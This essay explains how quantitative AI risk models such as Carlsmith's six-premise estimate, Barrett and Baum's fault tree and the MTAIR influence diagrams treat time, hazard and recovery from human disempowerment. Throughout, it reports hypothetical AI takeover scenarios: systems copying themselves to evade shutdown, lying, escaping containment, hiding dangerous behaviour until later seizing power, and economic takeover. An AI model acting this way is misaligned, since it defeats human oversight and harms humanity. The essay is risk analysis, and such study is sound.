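# How quantitative AI risk models treat human disempowerment over time

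## Disempowerment, risk models and the treatment of time

Human disempowerment means that humans lose effective influence over what happens to them and their civilisation. Some researchers think advanced artificial intelligence could cause this, and a few have built explicit models of the risk. These models consist of a list of conditions, a probability for each, and a rule for combining the probabilities. The output is usually a single probability that humans will permanently lose their influence by some date.

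A single probability of disempowerment can cover very different histories. Humans might lose control over AI for a week and then regain it, lose it gradually over thirty years, or lose it permanently in an afternoon. Whether combining these matters depends on what the estimate is for.

### Losing control of AI, and losing influence over the world

Official definitions of "loss of control" are mostly about AI systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review chaired by Yoshua Bengio, uses the phrase for scenarios in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025), refers to humans losing the ability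 to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Neither definition covers what people can still do with their own lives.

In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) think people care about keeping their influence over the world. They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They criticise much of the literature for assuming that losing control of AI leads directly to losing this influence, without showing how. The first can happen without the second. For example, an AI agent could copy itself onto rented servers and evade every search while courts, elections and the food supply carry on as before.

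Humans could also gradually lose influence without any AI system rebelling. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve human wants partly because they need human workers and human minds, and that this incentive weakens if the need disappears. A government funded by taxes on AI profits, for example, has little reason to keep its citizens represented. The paper defines disempowered people as those who cannot meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes, though they might still be comfortable. It separates relative disempowerment, in which humans stay rich while their share of economic influence shrinks, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs.

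Control is also a matter of degree. Chin and colleagues treat it as relative to who holds it and at what level, so one group can have control of a situation when another group has lost it. A modeller who represents human control as a yes-or-no variable has therefore already decided whose control counts, and over what.

Definitions differ on whether a loss of control that humans later reverse should count. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, found that the Code of Practice leaves room for recovery, whereas the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report required that there be no clear path back. The 2026 edition describes regaining control as "extremely costly or impossible", which covers both cases. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, bases a taxonomy of incidents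 on the distinction between the two. Governments need plans to contain the system, neutralise the threat and recover if regaining control is extremely costly, but only preparation beforehand helps if it is impossible.

Permanent disempowerment is a much stronger claim than loss of control. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) require both that humans lose meaningful influence and that realistic means of restoring it are permanently absent. Neither dependence on AI nor a temporary interruption of control is enough. In discussing civilisational collapse, they also point out that a failure to recover by a particular date does not prove that recovery is impossible. The same applies to disempowerment. Nobody can observe at the time that a loss of influence is permanent, so a modeller has to argue for permanence from causes. A probability of "permanent disempowerment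 by 2070" therefore includes a forecast that humans will have no realistic means of regaining influence at any time after 2070.

### Multiplying conditional probabilities

The arithmetic inside most of these models is one rule. The probability that two things both happen is the probability of the first, times the probability of the second given the first:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A)

The vertical bar means "given". The rule extends to chains of any length, and the steps don't have to be independent, because each later term is the probability of a step given all the earlier ones. Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) chains six premises this way, all with the same deadline of 2070.

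Sienicki and Sienicki use the rule to split the probability of an existential outcome (extinction, irreversible collapse or permanent disempowerment) into two branches. The first is the probability of an AI-mediated catastrophe multiplied by the probability that humanity then fails to avoid a permanent endpoint. The second is the probability of reaching a permanent endpoint without a catastrophe, such as through a slow handover of authority. They give no figures, but in an invented example, a 10% chance of catastrophe and an 80% chance of avoiding every permanent endpoint afterwards give a first-branch risk of 0.10 × 0.20 = 2%. If the second branch adds 1 percentage point, the total is 3%, and a model that omits that branch misses a third of the risk.

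Once several factors affect one another, a list of premises gets awkward and modellers draw a graph. A Bayesian network is a graph without loops in which each variable has a probability conditional on the variables pointing to it. Take three variables for one house over the coming month: a heavy storm, a failure of the basement pump, and a flooded basement. Arrows run from storm to pump failure (storms cut the power), from storm to flood, and from pump failure to flood. Suppose that:

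- a storm has a 10% chance;
- the pump fails 30% of the time in a storm month and 5% of the time otherwise;
- in a storm the basement floods with probability 80% if the pump has failed and 10% if it works;
- without a storm it never floods.

The chance of a flood is then 0.1 × (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 3.1%. Someone who left out the arrow from storm to pump would use the pump's average failure rate, 7.5%, and get about 1.5%, roughly half the correct figure.

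An influence diagram adds decisions and outcomes that somebody values. Here the decision might be whether to buy a backup battery, with an arrow into pump failure, and the valued outcome might be the repair bill. If the battery cuts pump failures in storms from 30% to 5%, the chance of a flood falls to 1.35%, and the owner can weigh that against the price. The *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) applied this style of diagram to debates about catastrophic AI risk.

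These graphs represent time only if the modeller adds it. The 10% probability of a storm is meaningful only once the modeller specifies the period it covers, such as a month or a decade. The graphs also cannot contain loops, so they cannot directly represent the feedback Kulveit and colleagues describe, in which economic power buys political influence, which then brings in more economic power. To represent it, the modeller has to copy each variable for every time step and draw arrows from each step's copies to the next.

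### Cumulative probability, hazard and survival

The vocabulary for risk over time comes from survival analysis, the statistics of waiting times. Chen (2024), in *An Introduction to Deep Survival Analysis Models for Predicting Time-to-Event Outcomes*, traces it back to a London life table of 1662 and to Edmond Halley, who in 1693 worked out the chance of dying within the next year in order to price annuities. The event need not be a death. For any event that may or may not have happened yet:

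- the cumulative probability F(n) is the chance that it has happened at least once by the end of year n;
- the survival probability S(n) is the chance that it has not, so S(n) = 1 − F(n);
- the hazard h(n) is the chance that it happens in year n, given that it has not happened before.

Halley's figure was a hazard. The review *Deep Learning for Survival Analysis* (2023) gives the formula that links hazard to survival when time comes in steps:

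S(n) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(n))

The multiplication rule applies to years as it does to premises. The probability of getting through n years without the event is the probability of getting through the first year, times the probability of getting through the second given the first, and so on.

A "100-year flood", for example, has a 1% chance of occurring in any given year. According to the US Geological Survey (USGS), in *We had a "100-year flood" two years in a row*, a house in the floodplain has a 26% chance of flooding at least once during a 30-year mortgage (1 − 0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.26). Adding up thirty 1% chances would give 30%, which is too high because it counts futures with more than one flood more than once.

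When events can strike at any moment, the hazard becomes a rate h(t). *Survival Analysis Revisited* (2025) derives the continuous formula from the stepwise one. Over a very short interval Δt the chance of no event is about 1 − h(t)Δt. Multiply all those intervals together and take logarithms, and since ln(1 − x) is close to −x for small x, the product turns into a sum and then into an integral:

S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ h(u) du)

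A constant rate of 0.01 events a year gives a 25.9% chance of at least one event over 30 years (1 − exp(−0.3)), almost the same as the 26.0% from a constant annual probability of 1%. Unlike a probability, a rate can exceed one. At a rate of 2 events a year, the chance of at least one event within the year is 86%.

Hazards that change differently over time can produce the same cumulative probability. A second house might stand behind a levee that engineers will spend ten years rebuilding. It faces a hazard of 2.97% a year until they finish, and none after that. Its chance of flooding over the thirty-year mortgage is also 26%. But the two owners should behave differently, because the second needs insurance now and can cancel it once the levee is rebuilt. After ten years without a flood, the first owner still faces an 18% chance of one over the remaining twenty, while the second faces zero.

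Survival analysis in this basic form stops at the first event, so it is poorly suited to anything that people can repair. Suppose a flood puts the first house out of use for one year. The chance that it floods at least once in thirty years is 26%, but the chance that it is out of use in year thirty is about 1%. Estimates of AI risk can be confused in the same way. "Humans lose control at least once by 2050", "humans lack control in 2050" and "humans have lost control for good by 2050" are different events with different probabilities, and only the last is permanent disempowerment.

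### Four grades of treating time

AI risk models can be sorted into four grades by how much detail they include about time, from least to most.

| Grade | Typical output | Question it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Undated probability | 10% that it ever happens | Is the danger serious enough to deserve attention? |
| Dated probability | 10% by 2070 | How large is the risk over one horizon, next to other risks over the same horizon? |
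| Snapshot series | 2% on 2028 inputs, 3% on 2029 inputs | How do changing conditions move the estimate? |
| Time-resolved model | The probability of each state of control in each year | How long do losses last, how often do humans recover, and what would action in a given year change? |

An undated probability of disempowerment depends on a strong assumption about how the hazard changes over time. If the hazard stays above some fixed positive level, however low, the cumulative probability approaches 100% over time. A 10% chance that disempowerment ever happens therefore implies that the hazard dwindles fast enough to add up to only about 0.105 over the rest of history. That may well be right, if humanity either fails early or learns to manage AI safely, but it is a substantive forecast and people rarely defend it as one.

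The probability of disempowerment by a given date is one point on the cumulative curve. A ten-year probability, for example, doesn't show whether the risk is concentrated in the first five years or the last five.

A snapshot series, made by rerunning a static model each year with new inputs, is easy to misread. If each run estimates the chance of disempowerment during that year, given that it has not happened yet, the results are hazards, and the product formula turns them into a cumulative curve. If each run estimates the chance of disempowerment by 2070, the results are successive estimates of the same probability, and combining them with that formula gives a meaningless result. In both cases, if a near miss in 2030 leads governments to harden their power grids, or discredits the regulator, the 2031 run will reflect that only if somebody changes the inputs by hand.

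In a time-resolved model, the state of human control in one year affects the probabilities for the next, so the model can include both recovery and a state from which recovery is impossible. It also requires more estimates. An argument with six premises needs six probabilities, while a thirty-year model in which humans are simply in control or not needs sixty, because each year has one probability of losing control and one of regaining it. Assuming constant rates reduces the sixty to two, but the results then depend mostly on that assumption. Since there is little data behind any of these figures, a careful single estimate may well be more trustworthy than a detailed curve of risk over time.

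Suppose two models both estimate a 10% chance of permanent disempowerment by 2070 but reach that figure by different paths over time. The difference doesn't matter if people value only the final outcome, can't act in the meantime, and won't revise the estimate before 2070. Those conditions may be close enough to true for ranking AI against other dangers over the same period.

A single probability of losing control to AI leaves out how long the loss would last, how fast it would happen and when. Even a temporary loss can do damage. In the worst cases Gruetzemacher considers, stopping a rogue system could mean shutting down power grids and accepting catastrophic collateral harm. Speed affects which preparations are worthwhile, because an incident that outruns human decision-making calls for automatic circuit-breakers already in place, while a slow loss leaves years for legislation. Timing matters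 when people revise their estimates. Two models might both put the total risk at 10%, but if no loss of control has happened by 2045, one might have nearly all of that risk still to come and the other almost none.

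## Finding the time assumptions in Carlsmith's six-premise estimate

Joe Carlsmith wrote *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* as an analyst at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. A dozen invited reviewers and a panel of experienced forecasters have since assigned their own probabilities to its premises. That makes it a good model for checking which assumptions about time a single probability contains, and whether they matter to the people who disagree about it.

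### Six premises and their product

Carlsmith is concerned with misaligned power-seeking, in which AI systems gain and keep power in ways nobody intended because of problems with their objectives. He focuses on what he calls APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems. These outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking or political strategy. They also make and carry out plans, and understand the world well enough to see how gaining power over people would affect those plans. The table gives his 2021 credences, or subjective probabilities, each conditional on the premises above it.

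| Premise (by 2070) | Credence | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems becomes possible and financially feasible | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in misaligned ways and collectively cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
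| 5. This scales to the permanent disempowerment of nearly all humans | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounds the result to 5%, and would add a percentage point or two for scenarios in which one of the premises is false but catastrophe still occurs. In May 2022 he raised the total to above 10%, in a note that gives no new credences for the premises. Greater confidence in premise 1 cannot explain the whole increase, because raising it to 100% and leaving the other five unchanged gives a product of only 7.9%. He must also have raised a later credence or given more weight to scenarios that don't satisfy all six premises.

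### One deadline for six kinds of claim

Carlsmith chose 2070 to remind readers that they or their children should live to see the claims confirmed or falsified. He adds that the main arguments don't depend on the date, and that a later one would raise his probability estimates.

Only premise 1 describes an event with an obvious date. Its 65% is a point on a cumulative curve, and the shape of that curve matters for everything below it, because the other premises have to come true in whatever time remains. Write q(t) for the chance that premises 2 to 6 all hold by 2070 if APS systems become feasible in year t. The estimate is then a sum over the years up to 2070:

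P = Σ P(feasible in year t) × q(t)

Carlsmith's last five credences multiply to 7.9%, an average of q(t) over all the arrival dates he thought possible. APS systems that arrive in 2068 have two years to disempower everyone before the 2070 deadline, while systems that arrive in 2028 have forty-two. Presumably q(t) is much higher for 2028, but the six credences aren't enough to work out how much higher.

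Premises 2 and 3 describe conditions that could hold in one decade but not the next. The difficulty of building an aligned system depends on the state of alignment research, and Carlsmith notes that fifty years is a long time to make progress. He still gives premise 3 a single credence for the whole period, although the risk depends on how hard alignment is during the years when companies are deploying these systems.

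Premise 4 sets a threshold of $1 trillion in total damage, whether it accumulates quickly or slowly. Misaligned agents could meet it by causing $1 trillion of damage in a single afternoon or by stealing $35 billion a year for thirty years, although a society has far more opportunity to respond to the thefts. For scale, Carlsmith puts the cost of Hurricane Katrina at about $160 billion and of Chernobyl at about $770 billion, and cites an estimate of $16 trillion for Covid-19 in the United States.

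Disempowerment in premise 5 must be permanent and cover nearly all humans. The model therefore doesn't include recovery as an event. If humans lose control and later regain it, premise 5 is false, however long the loss lasted. Premise 6 is mostly a value judgement about the future as a whole and has no timing of its own.

### Where correction and recovery go

Carlsmith discusses what happens between the first failure and the last in a chapter on "correction", his word for humans noticing misaligned power-seeking and stopping it. Correction ranges from easy cases, such as a laboratory shutting down a system that tried to open a Bitcoin wallet, to hard ones, such as humans having to eradicate a system that has copied itself onto an unknown number of computers.

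Carlsmith expects warning shots, in which people catch relatively weak systems lying, escaping containment or acquiring resources. Early ones are better because they are easier to control and leave more time to respond. But he doubts they will be enough. Developers might fix the behaviour without fixing its cause. For example, penalising lies might teach a system to avoid only the lies that people detect. Some developers will press ahead regardless. More capable systems will also be better at predicting which attempts humans would stop, so incidents could become rarer while the danger grows. That possibility is a problem for estimating a hazard from incident counts, because a quiet period might mean either safety or concealment.

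Later failures could be more severe, with systems stealing money or seizing infrastructure before humans contain them. Carlsmith thinks such incidents would lead to product recalls, new laws, international agreements and perhaps global bans, much as nuclear accidents reduced the use of nuclear power in countries like the United States. Each response would change developers' later incentives and constraints. A contained failure could also make things worse. He suggests that misaligned systems might behave well for years after deployment and seize power only once other systems have disrupted civilisation enough to make the attempt worthwhile. In both cases, the hazard in a given year depends on what happened in earlier years, as it would in a time-resolved model.

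Carlsmith also considers humans sharing power with misaligned systems. People might be unable to remove a system, or unwilling to take the steps required, such as shutting down the internet, and settle for a compromise or for confining it to some domain. He doubts that this would be stable, because a system with long-term goals would keep looking for ways to gain more power.

Very little of this history survives in the calculation. The following invented histories show how the model treats it.

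| What happens | First premise to fail | Counts towards the 5%? |
|---|---|---|
| Small incidents lead to strict regulation, and no large failure follows | 4 | No |
| A failure costs $5 trillion and humans contain it within a month | 5 | No |
| AI systems run the world from 2040 to 2055, then humans regain control | 5 | No |
| Humans and misaligned systems share power in 2070 | 5 | No |
| Humans lose all influence for good in 2069 | None | Yes |
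| Humans lose all influence for good in 2071 | 5 | No |

Carlsmith names the response to early warning shots as one reason for the 35% chance that premise 4 is false. The 40% for premise 5 covers everything that happens after the damage passes $1 trillion. On his numbers, the chance of a trillion-dollar failure that does not lead to permanent disempowerment by 2070 is 13.5% × 60%, or 8.1%. That is larger than the 5.4% chance of one that does, but the model doesn't describe how the more likely outcome would unfold.

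Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubts that so much probability belongs on outcomes between trillion-dollar damage and full disempowerment. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021), he argues that few systems would be able to do a trillion dollars of damage but unable to kill everyone, and that AI progress might pass through that range in a weekend. He also expects society to squander any warning it gets, as he predicted it would squander the lessons of Covid-19. In a published reply, Carlsmith describes a counterexample in which a rogue system crashes the financial system and releases a bioweapon, killing 50 million people, and humans regain control only by turning off the internet and destroying large numbers of computers. He thinks research bans would follow, and that states might threaten to bomb one another's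 largest computing clusters. Soares accepted that such an event might change minds but thought it unlikely to happen. Carlsmith had some sympathy with Soares's argument that few systems would fall in that range, and was considering revising premise 5 to reflect a closer link between trillion-dollar damage and full disempowerment. Multiplying the six premises' probabilities gives only the chance of the final outcome, so the calculation treats the scenario with 50 million deaths the same as one in which nothing went wrong.

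Another of Carlsmith's replies comes close to describing a time-resolved model in words. Soares had written that a system changes greatly when it starts to operate in the real world. Carlsmith questioned whether this would be one irrevocable switch. He expects developers to deploy systems in limited settings, learn what goes wrong and withdraw them when they see problems. Each step carries some probability of disaster, which depends on what people have understood by then, but the six premises don't represent this sequence of steps.

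### What the product leaves out

Like any single probability with an end date, the 5.1% doesn't show when humans might lose control, how long the loss would last, or how many temporary losses to expect before 2070, which could be none or five. The six credences behind it don't show this either.

The estimate also doesn't tell us how much risk would remain after a decade without a catastrophe. Let F be the part of the 5.1% that falls before 2035. If no catastrophe has happened by then, the chance of one by 2070 is (0.051 − F) / (1 − F). Since F could be anything from zero to 0.051, the remaining risk could also be anywhere in that range.

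### What reviewers and forecasters made of the premises

Open Philanthropy asked outside reviewers for their own probability estimates, and in 2023 it paid Good Judgment, a forecasting company, to have "superforecasters", people with unusually good records on shorter-term questions, assess the same premises. The reviewers' overall estimates range from 0.00002% to more than 77%. The table compares three of them with Carlsmith's original figures and the superforecasters' final median, which was published in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2023).

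| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Overall, by 2070 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, 2021 | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| David Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |
| Superforecasters, May 2023 | 80% | 90% | 58% | 25% | 5% | 40% | 1% |

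Figures like these are the best evidence that the six-premise format is useful. Aschenbrenner's total is a tenth of Carlsmith's, yet they agree exactly on premises 2, 3 and 4. They differ on when APS systems will arrive (by a factor of 2.6), whether humans can correct a large failure (a factor of 2), and how bad disempowerment would be (a factor of 1.9). Without the breakdown, they might have argued about alignment instead of these three questions.

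The superforecasters' medians imply about a 10% chance of trillion-dollar damage from misaligned AI by 2070, close to Carlsmith's 13.5%. But they give only a 5% chance that such damage would scale to permanent disempowerment, an eighth of his 40%. The six-premise format doesn't show why, because the same 5% would result if the superforecasters expected faster containment than Carlsmith does, long losses that humans eventually reverse, or a slow decline that is still incomplete in 2070.

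None of the reviewers' main objections was about the missing dates. Kokotajlo gave a median arrival date of 2030 for APS systems, and Neel Nanda thought that warning shots should be a separate variable, which would have made part of the path explicit. Good Judgment also asked its superforecasters some dated questions. They gave a 40% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2070 and, if that happened, a 6% chance of existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200. Multiplying these gives 2.4%. Their estimate for 2070 was 1%, so more than half of the risk would come after Carlsmith's deadline. The comparison is loose because the questions define the systems differently. The superforecasters gave an 80% chance of APS systems by 2070, compared with 40% for AGI, and Carlsmith wonders whether the definitions justify so large a gap.

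He did not move far towards the superforecasters' total. Their written arguments had not persuaded him, he was unsure how far to trust their record on questions this distant, and he had already allowed for thoughtful people being less worried than he was. He also regards premise 6 as largely a matter of ethics, where forecasting skill doesn't help much.

### Later figures, and premise 1 in 2026

Other researchers rebuilt the chain as an influence diagram in 2023, using the modelling software Analytica. Carlsmith's own figures have become less specific about time. The 2021 estimate had a deadline and a breakdown, and the 2022 revision kept the deadline. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (November 2025), Carlsmith gave a "double-digit" chance, with no date or breakdown, that the technology AI companies are building destroys humanity's entire future.

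In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), Carlsmith argues that humanity survives only if people have enough time at each stage of AI development to make the next stage safe. To illustrate how two countries might reason, he uses invented probabilities of extinction, 50% if one of them rushes to build superintelligence and 10% if neither does. The two cases differ in pace, which is not in any of the six premises.

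Premise 1 now looks close to settled. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Axios that models are "getting superhuman in many of their capabilities" (*Here's how AI could kill us all*, 2026). Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, puts more than 60% on AI systems being capable of fully autonomous research and development by the end of 2028 (X-Risk Daily, *Anthropic co-founder predicts 60%+ chance of fully automated AI R&D*, 2026). Carlsmith's 65% is almost the same credence, but his deadline is 42 years later and his milestone is probably less demanding. Most of the remaining doubt is about strategic awareness, which is hard to establish from outside a system.

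If premise 1 is set to 100%, the later premises need new credences that take the arrival date into account, and probably higher ones. Leaving them unchanged gives 7.9%, which is an average over arrival dates that included the 2050s and 2060s. Early arrival leaves less time for safety research beforehand and more years before the deadline in which things can go wrong. Soares said his odds would be much better if AGI came after 2070. Carlsmith was less sure of the connection, and described the difficulty of alignment as fairly uncorrelated with timelines. But a problem of fixed difficulty is harder to solve in five years than in forty, as his own 2026 argument implies.

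People also overlook deadlines when they compare headline numbers. In September 2026, TechSpot (2026) quoted Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, as putting the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. Carlsmith's 2022 figure was also above 10%, but it covered forty-eight years rather than ten. Hubinger's figure was for extinction, a narrower outcome than disempowerment.

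### The case for leaving time out

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith gives numbers to communicate his best guess and make disagreement more productive, not to forecast how events would unfold. He says the premises are too imprecise for a prediction market. The total ranged from about 0.1% to 40% when he tried optimistic and pessimistic values for the premises, and his central estimate drifted between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. A year-by-year curve based on such unstable estimates would mostly be noise. He also considered scenarios of repeated failure and response difficult to analyse in detail because they involve so many actors and feedback loops. A single estimate was enough for him to address whether the danger deserves serious attention.

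Another defence of the short chain is that extra steps bring extra bias. In *The multiple stage fallacy*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who named the problem, attributes it chiefly to people failing to condition each stage on the earlier ones. His example is the statistician Nate Silver, who broke Donald Trump's path to the 2016 Republican nomination into stages. To estimate the later stages, Silver needed to imagine what he would believe about Trump after seeing him get through the earlier ones. Yudkowsky suspects that Silver used his existing beliefs instead. He adds that even people who know they should condition this way find it hard to update far enough on events they are only imagining.

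Soares argues that someone who wants to look reasonably uncertain will give each of n steps a probability near one half, so the product will be near 1 in 2ⁿ. That is about 1.5% for six steps and 12.5% for three, and he finds it suspicious that Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two. His own estimate also changed with the number of premises, from 77% on a three-premise version of the argument to 69% on the six-premise version.

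Carlsmith had anticipated some of this criticism. His three-premise version, with credences of 65%, 35% and 20%, also comes to about 5%, though he admits that he was used to thinking in six premises. He had also restated the argument in terms of avoiding catastrophe, which gave a 95% chance of avoiding it. Soares replied that this restatement was no check at all, because in it humanity avoids catastrophe if any one of several things goes right, so moderate probabilities raise the chance of survival. He wanted survival written as a chain of requirements too, and suggested that it might need at least twenty years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem and a competent research culture. Probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% for these give a 22.5% chance of survival.

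Carlsmith replied that some arguments really do have many parts. For example, being struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, shortly after winning the lottery, requires several unlikely events, and merging them into one premise would hide that. An argument should instead be divided where its real uncertainties are. He thought three stages were close to the minimum for AI risk. He also doubted that survival requires all three of Soares's conditions, since humanity might survive with less preparation or a worse research culture.

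The later estimates support Soares to some extent. Kokotajlo's six credences multiply to 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%. The superforecasters' medians multiply to 0.2%, a fifth of the 1% they gave directly. Part of the superforecasters' gap may arise because the product of a group's medians need not equal the median of its members' products. This can't explain Kokotajlo's gap, since his figures come from one person, but his overall estimate may include catastrophes outside the six premises.

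A time-resolved model that gives each year a probability of permanent loss has many more than six terms, but the same bias pushes its total risk up rather than down. This is because the model multiplies the probabilities of surviving each year, whereas a premise-based estimate multiplies the probabilities of the steps required for a catastrophe. A forecaster who uses 1% for each year, feeling that no sensible figure could be lower, will arrive at 26% over thirty years, and one who uses 5% will arrive at 79%. A modeller can check for this bias by estimating the same risk once through premises and once through years. If the two totals are far apart, at least one set of inputs reflects the format more than the evidence.

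## Finding the time assumptions in influence diagrams and Bayesian networks

Carlsmith's six premises form a single chain, so they describe one route to catastrophe. Researchers who wanted to model several routes, or causes that act at more than one point, drew graphs instead. Most of these graphs include some information about time, such as a growth rate or an input that rises every year. None of them allows for humans losing control and later regaining it.

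### Barrett and Baum's fault tree

*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) combines a fault tree with an influence diagram. A fault tree starts from a feared outcome and works down through the combinations of events that could cause it. An AND gate means all the events below it must happen, and an OR gate means any one is enough. The feared outcome here is a major global catastrophe caused by a superintelligence, an AI significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects. The superintelligence arises through "takeoff", in which a "seed" AI builds a better AI, which builds a better one, and so on.

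The catastrophe happens only if all six conditions hold: takeoff can produce superintelligence, someone builds the seed AI, containment fails, humans fail to make the AI's goals safe, the AI does not make its own goals safe, and nothing deters it from acting on them. The influence diagram adds interventions, such as review boards for risky research.

Every variable is either true or false. Barrett and Baum gave no probabilities or dates because they thought the quantities too uncertain to estimate without much more research. The top of the tree is catastrophe, and they assume for the paper's purposes that humanity losing control of its own destiny is not in itself a catastrophe, though they acknowledge that this is contestable. Disempowerment is one layer down, where a superintelligence gains a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough for complete world domination. Anyone using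 the tree to study disempowerment should stop there and ignore the three conditions about goals and deterrence, because people ruled by a benevolent superintelligence have still lost their influence.

The tree represents time as a sequence of stages. Humans have time to intervene during a soft takeoff but not during a hard one. Developers can make the AI's goals safe before or during takeoff, but Barrett and Baum assume that later attempts would fail because a superintelligence could presumably resist them. Containment might still work at that stage, but if it also fails, the tree has no branch in which humans recover.

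Even this coarse division of time made the model much larger. Barrett and Baum list three approaches to safe goals and five ways each can fail, which makes 15 combinations. Separating failures before takeoff from failures during it makes 30, and research funding could affect each one differently. They were also unsure whether safe goals require successful work in both periods, so that a failure in either is enough to cause disaster, or in only one, so that both have to fail. If each period had, for illustration, an independent 50% chance of failure, the overall chance of failure would be 75% in the first case and 25% in the second.

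They also describe a trade-off that depends on when a seed AI is built. An earlier one would run on weaker hardware, so its takeoff would probably be slower and easier to contain, but its designers would have had less time to make it safe. The tree has no dates, so it can't represent either effect.

### MTAIR's points of no return

The *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* grew out of a diagram of disagreements about AI risk by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah. From 2021 to 2022, the team expanded it into a large model in the Analytica software, with modules on hardware, routes to advanced AI, takeoff, safety research and ways of failing. They concentrated on the model's structure and left most of the probabilities for experts to supply later. Much of the aim was to show where people disagree, and a model can be useful for that without specifying when events happen.

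The main milestone is high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), roughly AI that can do almost all the economically relevant intellectual work that humans do. The team planned to estimate when HLMI arrives, among other quantities. The final outputs are probabilities of reaching "points of no return", states from which existential catastrophe is very likely. These outputs have no dates of their own. The team ended the model at these points because catastrophe could unfold in so many ways.

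This choice avoids a lot of speculation, but it leaves out how long after the point of no return the catastrophe might come, and what people could still do in the meantime. The model also can't represent escape from a state where catastrophe is "very likely" but not certain, even if one civilisation in ten would escape.

There are two main outputs. In "Catastrophically Misaligned HLMI", one project or coalition gains a decisive strategic advantage and uses it disastrously. "Loss of Control" covers cases where nobody gains such an advantage, and it has three forms:

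- in a slow-rolling catastrophe, many AI systems pursue poor proxies for what people want and gradually send civilisation off course;
- in a correlated automation failure, many misaligned systems seek influence and together take power from humans;
- in "Extreme Moloch", AI does what its users want, but competition between those users destroys most of what they value.

The first might take decades and the second could be sudden, but each is a single event with a single probability in the model. Both probably require an economy that depends on AI, since otherwise people might be able to switch the systems off or recover after a collapse. The possibility of recovery therefore affects the probability of reaching the point of no return, but the model doesn't represent people losing control, spending some years without it and then recovering.

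The "Correct course as we go" module comes closest to describing a process. It covers two ways of fixing problems after HLMI arrives. Humans might notice dangerous behaviour and stop it, or early AI systems might advance safety research faster than they advance capabilities. The first way is easier if the systems are corrigible, meaning they accept correction. If they aren't, success depends on whether they hide their behaviour and how quickly AI is improving.

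The module reduces this repeated activity to one probability that course correction works. That probability contains an unstated assumption about the number of dangerous incidents. If humans catch each incident with 90% probability, independently of the others, their chance of catching every incident is 90% when there is one and 12% when there are twenty. An expert who gives a single figure for the module therefore has to guess the number of incidents as well as the chance of catching each one.

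### Takeoff speed and the economic-takeover calculation

MTAIR treats time most explicitly in its takeoff modules. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, which describes these modules, defines takeoff speed as the growth rate of the world economy, or its nearest equivalent, once HLMI is a mature technology. Faster growth makes course correction harder, makes society more likely to depend on AI, and widens the leading project's advantage over its rivals.

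The model's estimate of speed depends first on whether there will be an "intelligence explosion", in which better AI does better AI research, which produces better AI still. On the software side, this requires that further improvements don't become steeply harder, that there is no ceiling just above human level, and that the bottleneck is intelligence rather than a slow physical process. An explosion could also happen through hardware in a similar way. If there is an explosion, the model assumes roughly hyperbolic growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the last. Otherwise, the economy moves to a new steady growth rate. The starting estimate comes from the accelerations after the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions, which on their own suggest that the economy would double every few days or weeks. The team then adjusted this for how hard further improvements in AI seem to be,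 and planned to put a wide distribution around the result.

This graph represents an intelligence explosion, which is a feedback loop, as a yes-or-no variable. The modeller decides from the conditions whether the loop will run away, and other variables in the network depend on that answer. The network doesn't calculate how capable the systems are after three months, or whether anyone could interrupt the process in the fourth month. The arrows also don't necessarily show the order of events. For example, one runs from the date of HLMI to the number of breakthroughs it needed, because an early date would be evidence that few were necessary.

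The team use the growth rate to calculate whether one project could take over the world by economic growth alone, without seizing anything or attacking anyone. The calculation has three steps:

1. Estimate the project's size relative to the world economy just before it reaches HLMI, and its growth rate afterwards.
2. Work out how long it would take to exceed half of world output.
3. Compare that with its lead time, the period before rivals catch up. If the lead is longer, the project takes over.

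If the rest of the world barely grows in the meantime, the time required is

T = d × log₂(R / P)

where d is the project's doubling time, P its initial output and R the output of everyone else. A project that starts with 0.1% of world output needs about ten doublings. If it doubles every month, it needs ten months, so a one-year lead is enough. If it doubles every year, it needs ten years, and a one-year lead is useless.

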